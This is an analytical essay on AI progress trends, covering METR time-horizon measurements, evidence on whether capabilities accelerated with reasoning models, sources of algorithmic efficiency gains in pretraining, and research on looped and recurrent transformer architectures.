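Models soon outgrew METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) added longer ones in January, but had measured how long people took for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

Two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, and at the recent pace horizons would take over a year to grow that much. When a model passes nearly every task, a few successes or failures on the longest ones can change the estimate a lot.

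The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

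Equal multiples of human time may also not be equally hard for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This can't explain the faster progress since o3, whose horizon was already 1 hour 32 minutes. If anything, it suggests that METR's chart overstated the progress of earlier models.

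On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The researchers had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. By then, this measure hadn't shown the slowdown that Ord's argument implies.

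The models did much worse on the new judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new evaluations at METR's request, but its staff considered none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this because no program can quickly check the result.

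Ordinary work inside the companies is another difficult case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real projects are messier than test tasks. A constant gap would not change the doubling time. More seriously, Naam claims that the gap is growing, which would mean METR's chart overstates how quickly AI is becoming useful at work.

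### One change or a continuous acceleration?

A sudden change of method should produce a bend or a jump in the trend, and a self-reinforcing process should produce a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible trend shapes on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated both steps.

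On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training them for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

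This is good evidence that something changed around the time of o1, but weaker evidence about the shape of the trend, because several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The two-line version also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since Epoch AI already knew that the difference between reasoning and other models had turned out to matter. Longer thinking, heavier reinforcement learning and other changes came within a few months of each other, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

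The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. This and the results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that progress sped up in fewer areas than the headline figures imply.

### One doubling per company

In November 2026, the commentator nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the trend looks different when each company is plotted separately. Only OpenAI sped up in 2024, but because it led the field at the time, its acceleration looked like everyone's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and it took over the lead. The field as a whole did not double its pace twice, since it is not now moving four times as fast as before 2024.

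Epoch AI's published scores support the part about 2024:

| Company | Period | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 125.8 to 128.3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 128.3 to 150.0 | 18 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 119.2 to 130.0 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 130.0 to 146.4 | 13 |

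The early rates are very rough, because GPT-4's confidence interval is 18 points wide and choosing a different first model would change the rates. Even so, OpenAI's pace clearly changed in 2024, while Anthropic's hardly did.

The cause of Anthropic's later acceleration is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra interprets the assessment as attributing most of the current pace to AI doing research. She estimates that this would require AI to make researchers' labour roughly ten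 times as productive, since computing power hasn't sped up to match. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one that OpenAI had in 2024, caused by large-scale reinforcement learning and arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The argument has a gap, though. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points more than the company's best model of four months earlier. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have increased its reinforcement learning substantially only later that year, and the company hasn't published the figures that would show it.

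Some explanations combine the two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour caused much of the acceleration but thinks reinforcement learning also made progress easier. Outsiders can't settle the question from the published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's pace should level off as OpenAI's did if nostalgebraist is right, but keep rising if AI labour is the main cause.

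### Was it a breakthrough?

GPT-4.5 offers a rough way to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match o1. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. It scored 8.8 points higher on the ECI. At that rate, matching o1's gain of 14 points would have taken about 40 times GPT-4o's compute, and matching o3's 18.5 points about 120 times. These are probably underestimates, because some of GPT-4.5's gain must have come from better methods. A 40-fold increase might have been just about affordable within a few years, but each answer from such a large model would also have cost far more.

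By that test, reasoning training was a breakthrough in mathematics and programming, where its advantage was greatest. The case is much weaker for tasks that depend on judgement. Earlier scaling made reasoning training possible, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. It also drew on reinforcement learning, which researchers had used for decades, and chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from 2022.

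Redwood Research objects more generally to treating an advance like this as a reason to expect faster progress. Steady trends are the sum of many hard-won advances, some of them large, and each one looks to the people working on it like a reason to expect above-trend progress. Without new advances the trend would have slowed, so the next big one may only keep it going. That may well prove true, but reasoning models did more than keep the trend going. OpenAI's pace rose several-fold, although it had been unusually slow the year before.

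Nobody seems to have used prediction loss to forecast the change, and it's hard to see how anyone could have, since GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss. At most, a falling loss could have suggested that pretrained models were starting to solve hard problems occasionally, the point where reinforcement learning becomes useful. To find that point, a forecaster would have needed to sample many answers from the models and check them, and the loss curve would have added little.

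## Where efficiency gains came from: a few large ideas or many small ones

Reasoning models changed the trend in test scores abruptly, though people disagree about exactly when. Pretraining seems to have improved much more steadily, with the compute needed to reach a given loss halving roughly every eight months. That trend could be the sum of hundreds of small improvements, or it could come from one or two large ideas whose benefits grew as companies trained bigger models. In the second case, the trend might fade if training compute stopped growing.

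### Estimating compute efficiency

One training method is ten times as compute-efficient as another if it reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. The most direct way to measure this is to train models with both methods, but nobody had done so for the whole history of language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results instead. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula, without a floor, in which parameters and training tokens become more effective every year:

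$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the date in years, and *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>D</sub> are the rates at which parameters and data become more effective. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given loss falls each year by a factor of *e*<sup>*g*<sub>N</sub> + *g*<sub>D</sub></sup>.

Ho and colleagues' best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. They extrapolated to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, although their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Over those nine years, the two ends of the interval imply gains of 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

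The formula assumes smooth progress, so the fit can't show whether progress was smooth. Ho and colleagues also tried letting the pace change once, testing the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 separately. Only a change in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, made a large difference, but they had few models from before then. They also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted nearly as well. The results are therefore compatible with both a line that shifts a little every year and one that became steeper.

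Whitfill (2025) raises a more damaging objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, so a statistical fit can attribute gains from better methods to scale, or the reverse. Controlled experiments put the data exponent at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. The halving time would then be over six years.

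That correction is probably too large, because the 0.37 describes only the part of the loss above the floor, while the 0.04 comes from a formula with no floor. However, Ho and colleagues found that adding a floor hardly changed their exponents, and they blame the range of model sizes in their data instead. Whitfill also shows that the bias could be in the opposite direction if the companies with the best methods also use the most data.

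Other estimates differ even more. Anson Ho, in a newsletter for Epoch AI, found published ranges spanning 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Collecting more published scores may not help much. In later work on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues had too little data to tell whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

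### Retraining the old methods

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained modern transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, on the same text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements, which had changed how the network encodes token order, where it rescales its internal values, what function its neurons apply, and how the learning rate falls during training.

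Measured one at a time, the gains from the four improvements multiply to 3.55-fold, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original Model T. If components work best with others of their own period, swapping them one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed. This is a good reason to distrust any total obtained by multiplying a long list of published efficiency gains.

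The LSTM comparison gave a very different result. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the remaining loss to 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern transformer and 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM. The transformer's line is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. These figures follow from the two formulas:

| Compute for the transformer (FLOP) | Loss | Compute for an LSTM to match it (FLOP) | Ratio |
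|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5.4 | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.2 | 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.4 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 220 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.9 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,300 |

The transformer therefore seems to be the kind of design that Hestness and colleagues had not yet found in 2017, and its efficiency gain grew with compute until it amounted to a breakthrough. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the sixfold saving was a convenience, because anyone could have used six times as much compute instead. At 10<sup>21</sup> operations, an LSTM would have needed more compute to match it than anyone had used to train a language model in 2020.

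Following the Chinchilla recommendations also saves more compute at large scales, but Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the saving stays below tenfold for most of the range up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

They then estimated the total gain at the scale of each year's largest training runs. In their revised version of November 2026, the total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to an early transformer accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else for about 2.6-fold. Gains multiply, so it is natural to compare their logarithms, and on that scale the two large changes make up 88% of the progress. The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' best estimate but well inside their range.

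The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured results at 10<sup>16</sup> operations fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total in the first version of the paper was 6,930-fold. Researchers also have years of experience training large transformers but little with large LSTMs, so better training methods for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But all the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which hides much of the transformer's advantage on long passages. The two large changes still dominated in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

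### How one idea can look like steady progress

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that if the field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then done nothing but train bigger ones, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. A researcher could easily have mistaken that growth for years of new discoveries.

Whether Ho and colleagues' method leads to this mistake depends on the data. With enough small models from later years, the fit would show that they were no better than small models from 2018. But the biggest models are mostly the newest, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effects of scale hard to separate from those of better methods.

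The measured rate of progress also depends on what people compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but remains twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with transformers shows how much new methods have contributed since the transformer.

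The constant factor of two for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>, both growing with scale. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, mixture of experts is, like the transformer, one of the few ideas whose gains grow with scale.

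### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed, so their results leave out better data, which may be the most important source of steady improvement. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested data and methods together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe (GPT-2 through OLMo 2) and a public dataset (OpenWebText through UltraFineWeb). They trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations each, and compared them by their scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead of by loss.

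At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains should multiply to about 44-fold, and the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest data (1.57-fold a year). The two kinds of improvement seem to overlap a good deal, much like the transformer improvements that Gundlach and colleagues undid.

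The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest change in method. This makes the small contribution from recipes less surprising. The size of the data effect also depends on the benchmarks. Training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests suit models trained on general English prose. Testing on coding problems might have reversed that order.

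Data may well lose its lead at the leading companies' scale. Removing bad text helps a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb the bad text along with the good, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites work in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Recipes probably matter more at large scale than the experiment suggests, because many of their improvements were designed to stop big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory and are hardly needed in a test at 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

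But Patel and Han tested only better selections from public text, not writing that companies commission from experts or text that AI systems generate for training. The leading companies spend heavily on both. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence about small models trained on public text, but applying it to the leading companies would be a mistake without a larger experiment.

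### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is an example of a long series of small improvements. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The fastest run holds the record. In an April 2026 study, METR classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or an average of about 4.6% per record.

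Most of the gain came from ordinary work. METR's researcher, with help from an AI system, rated how hard each idea would have been to find. The two easiest categories, which include changing a setting or updating a software library, together produced a 21-fold improvement. Adopting a newly released attention library alone gave a 30% improvement. Ideas that contestants imported directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7-fold, those they adapted 3.0-fold, and those they invented 1.6-fold.

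The best-known invention is Muon, a new way of calculating how to adjust the weights after each batch. It appeared as early as the third record, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in far larger models. METR classes it as a breakthrough because it was original and widely adopted. By the stricter test of how much compute the old method would have needed to match it, Muon looks like an efficiency gain rather than a breakthrough.

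Contestants invented more as they ran out of existing ideas to borrow. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records came from inventions. The rapid early progress therefore came mostly from applying existing knowledge to a new problem, and only part of the 31-fold gain over two years came from new discoveries. METR cites two separate analyses that start from the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

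Four of the records, all set since late 2025, credit both an AI agent and a human. None of the four ideas was deep by METR's standard, but they were much like the ideas behind other recent records, and four cases are too few to show a difference. An agent called Station noticed that the compiled code had ignored one of the settings for months, which the human contestants had missed. The records show that agents can contribute to this kind of work, but not how much they speed it up, because nobody has published how many failed attempts the agents made, how much compute they used or how closely people directed them.

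The rules also keep the contest from identifying ideas that save more on larger models, the kind Gundlach and colleagues found most important. A method that saves 5% on a small model and 90% on a huge one would look like any other minor record. Some tricks may work only at the small size used in the contest, as its founder, Keller Jordan, has warned.

### What company insiders see

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a pattern similar to the speedrun's. He wrote that leading companies regularly find ways to save compute, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold, and guessed that the combined gain is around fourfold a year.

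Byrnes doubts that better methods alone raised efficiency fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a 16,000-fold gain, but he estimates that changes to the core learning method since the transformer have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he suggests that some of the remaining gain is double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the difficulty of connecting them cuts the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in method, although an outside observer would see only that it had bought more compute.

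Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei can see results that outsiders can't. Still, the objection is serious. Engineering of this kind has a limit, since no company can use more than 100% of its chips' capacity.

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows how several sources of efficiency can combine. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. By Byrnes's rough guess, cheaper hardware contributed sixfold, better learning methods fivefold, engineering 2.5-fold and better data eightfold, so no single source dominates.

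### Fixed scale and rising scale

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once they are sorted by scale:

| Study | Scale | Gain per year | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Rising, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | Not separated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Rising, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | The transformer |
| Patel and Han | Fixed at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | Better data |
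| NanoGPT speedrun, including progress since 2019 | Fixed at 124 million parameters | 1.6- to 1.7-fold | Many small changes |

The last two rows agree partly by coincidence, because the speedrun holds the data fixed, while Patel and Han's figure comes mostly from data. Their recipes alone improved by only 1.24-fold a year. Speedrun contestants, who tune everything for one model and one target, can probably save more than developers who want a recipe that works at many sizes.

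Forethought compares efficiency gains under two assumptions about compute, using a single set of estimates from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 when measured with compute growing as it did historically, but only 155-fold when every model uses 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The halving time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM.

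Test scores point the same way. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), scale accounts for more than 100% of the leading models' improvement on MMLU-Pro. Better methods mattered most for smaller models, where they let developers reach nearly the same score with far fewer parameters. Among those methods, the ones shared across the field and the ones belonging to particular companies contributed about equally.

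The pretraining ideas that mattered most at large scale have therefore arrived irregularly. The transformer is the clear example, and nothing since has had a comparable effect on loss. Progress has been steadier for anyone training models of a fixed size, who gained from many small improvements in data, settings and software. The loss of the best models fell smoothly mainly because companies kept increasing compute, which produced further efficiency gains from the transformer every year.

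If compute stopped growing, those savings would stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, and capabilities eventually stagnate if compute is fixed. This matters for any forecast in which AI systems speed up research faster than companies can build data centres.

Scale-dependent ideas are also hard to recognise early. The transformer's sixfold saving at 10<sup>15</sup> operations gave little hint of how much it would save with a million times more compute. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that differences between designs can almost vanish after careful tuning even at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which is close to 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The next idea of this kind could already be in print with unimpressive results. Researchers could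 also notice it only when they experiment with far more compute, in which case the small number of large ideas found so far is weak evidence of how many remain.

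## Networks with feedback loops, 1980s–2026

The transformer succeeded partly because its designers removed a feedback loop. Researchers are now trying to restore a loop without losing the transformer's speed. This is one of the few changes to the network itself that might make the loss curve steeper.

Recurrent networks, which date from the 1980s, keep their running summary of a text in a hidden state, a list of numbers that changes with each token:

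$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*, *h*<sub>t</sub> is the state after the network has read it, and *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the same set of layers at every position. These networks were hard to train because learning from a word 100 tokens back requires sending a correction backwards through 100 steps, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9 at each step, only 0.003% of the correction arrives, and if it is 1.1, the correction grows about 14,000-fold.

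The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has a memory that changes mostly by addition, so training corrections can travel much further back through a sequence without fading. But LSTMs still had to process tokens in order, and researchers replaced them with transformers, which train in parallel, use long contexts better and seem to gain more from extra compute.

Removing the loop limited how many steps a network can compute in sequence. An LSTM that has read 1,000 tokens has applied its layers 1,000 times in a row, each time building on the previous result. A transformer with 48 layers can apply at most 48 layers in a row before it produces the next token, however long the text is.

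### Three ways to put a loop back

Chain of thought is the simplest way to add a feedback loop, because it needs no change to the network. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing down the working for a hard maths problem. Its weakness is that each token carries only about 17 bits.

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in December 2024, feeds the hidden state from the model's last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each could in principle hold 65,536 bits, though the usable amount is probably far smaller. The drawback is that training has to compute the states in order, as with an LSTM, because each state depends on the one before.

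The remaining way is to repeat a block of layers before the model produces any output. The Universal Transformer (2018) applied a single layer again and again, and could stop earlier at some positions than at others. ALBERT, from 2019, also reused its layers, mainly to save memory. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, describe the general form, which with one common addition is

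$$e = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r, e) \ \text{ for } r = 0, \dots, R-1, \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_R).$$

A few opening layers, *P*, turn the text *x* into an internal representation *e*. The core, *F*<sub>θ</sub>, then updates the hidden state *h* in *R* passes, using the same weights θ each time. The core also receives *e* on every pass, so the state doesn't have to preserve the whole question. Some closing layers, *G*, turn the final state into a prediction. Some models have no separate opening or closing layers and loop the entire stack.

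Looped models keep the transformer's main advantage in training. Raschka points out that a recurrent network loops from one token to the next, while a looped model loops through its layers. Each pass can therefore process every token of a training text at once.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt describes eight boxes, each containing the number of another box: 1→5, 2→7, 3→8, 4→6, 5→3, 6→1, 7→4 and 8→2. Starting from box 1, four steps lead through boxes 5, 3 and 8 to box 2. Each lookup depends on the one before, so a network that does one lookup per layer needs four layers.

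There is a faster method. In each round, every box replaces its note with the note in the box it currently points to:

| Round | Steps covered by each note | Note in box 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

In round 3, for example, box 1 points to box 3, and box 3's two-step note is 2. Eleven rounds cover 1,024 steps. Each round needs only a few layers because attention can do the lookups for all the boxes in parallel.

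The number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A looped model can run more rounds for longer chains, reusing the same weights because every round is the same operation. Chain of thought can also handle longer chains, but at one lookup per token it would take about 1,000 tokens where the loop needs 11 rounds.

Theorists have proved general versions of these points. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal on graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve this problem, but one of fixed depth can't solve it for inputs of every length unless some widely believed conjectures about computation are false. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier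 shown that chain of thought also removes this limit, because a transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped model can reproduce *m* steps of chain of thought in *m* passes. Le and colleagues point out that the looped model in the proof also has *m* extra token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads, so the passes alone don't account for the result.

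These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with pointer chains on a cycle of 16 nodes. They compared a four-layer block run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which has eight times as many parameters. They trained each five times from different random starting points and counted a run as successful if it was at least 80% accurate at every length from 1 to 15 steps:

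| Learning rate | Looped runs that succeeded | Ordinary runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary network could therefore do the task, but only with a narrower range of training settings. On a cycle of 32 nodes, it never exceeded one step. The looped model reached six steps in one of three runs and at most one step in the other two.

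Inside the looped model, the intermediate nodes became readable from the hidden state one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary network, nothing was readable for 25 layers, and then the whole chain appeared between layers 26 and 30. This suggests that repeating a block helps training find a step-by-step method. It is less clear that the same happens in models trained on ordinary text, because other researchers looked for a step-by-step chain in one such model, Huginn, and found little evidence of it.

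### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, was the first looped language model with billions of parameters to attract wide attention. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers and two closing layers surround a core of four, which runs 32 times on average during training, for a total of 132 layer applications. The number of passes through the core varies at random from batch to batch, so that users can later choose how many to run. To save memory, training sends corrections back through only the last eight passes. Huginn's scores on reasoning tests improved as it ran more passes, with its weights unchanged.

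Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, was trained on more data but runs only four passes. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, these matched ordinary transformers with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

Ouro loops its whole stack and has a gate that estimates after each pass whether to stop. If the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three passes, the cumulative probability of stopping is 0.2 after one pass, 0.6 after two and 0.84 after three. With a threshold of 0.5, the model uses the result of the second pass. Without a correction, training would push the gate towards always using the last pass, because later passes predict better, so they get more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the gate for spreading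 its probabilities across the passes. Raschka notes that one released implementation computes all four passes before selecting an answer, so stopping early saves no computation there.

Ouro has fewer parameters than the 8-billion-parameter models it is compared with, but it needs more compute. Four passes through its 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through a 10-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loop.

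Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained every model on the same 336 billion tokens. The looped model in this table stores 28 layers and runs the middle 12 eight times, for 112 layer applications:

| Test | 28 layers, no loop | 28 layers, looped | 112 separate layers | Share of the gap that the loop closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
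| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 94% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% | 57% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49% |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 21.3% | 28.7% | 42.1% | 35% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% | 25% |

The loop helps most with calculation and least with recalling facts. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment, in which looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A second pass lets a model do more computation to combine facts, but it adds no parameters for storing new ones.

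The 112-layer network is the fair comparison on compute because it does about as much work per token as the looped model, and it beats the looped model on every test in the table. Huang and colleagues got a closer result with mixture-of-experts models. With training and running compute matched, a looped model storing 8 billion parameters scored higher than one with 112 separate layers on GSM8K and on DROP, a reading test, and did equally well on MATH500. The looped model stored 75% fewer parameters, which is valuable when memory is the main constraint.

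The design of the loop also affects performance. Looping only the middle layers gave a MATH500 score 12 points higher than looping the whole stack. Feeding the input back in on every pass then improved coding and the use of information in the prompt, but lowered both maths scores. Starting from a random state, as Huginn does, brought no consistent benefit.

### Tiny models that solve puzzles

The most surprising scores for networks with loops came from ones that are not general language models. *Recursive Transformers* describes the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) as two recurrent modules that update at different speeds, and the Tiny Recursive Model, from later that year, as a simpler version with one small network. With only 27 million parameters, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 32% of the puzzles in a test on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of Chollet's visual puzzles. The Tiny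 Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, and its developer reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle contest, tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model were responsible for its score. The two-speed design contributed little, since replacing it with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about five points. Much more of the gain came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly revises its whole answer, especially when training included those revisions. The model had also trained on the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. It kept most of its score when ARC Prize removed the other training puzzles, so it was mostly fitting the particular puzzles in the test.

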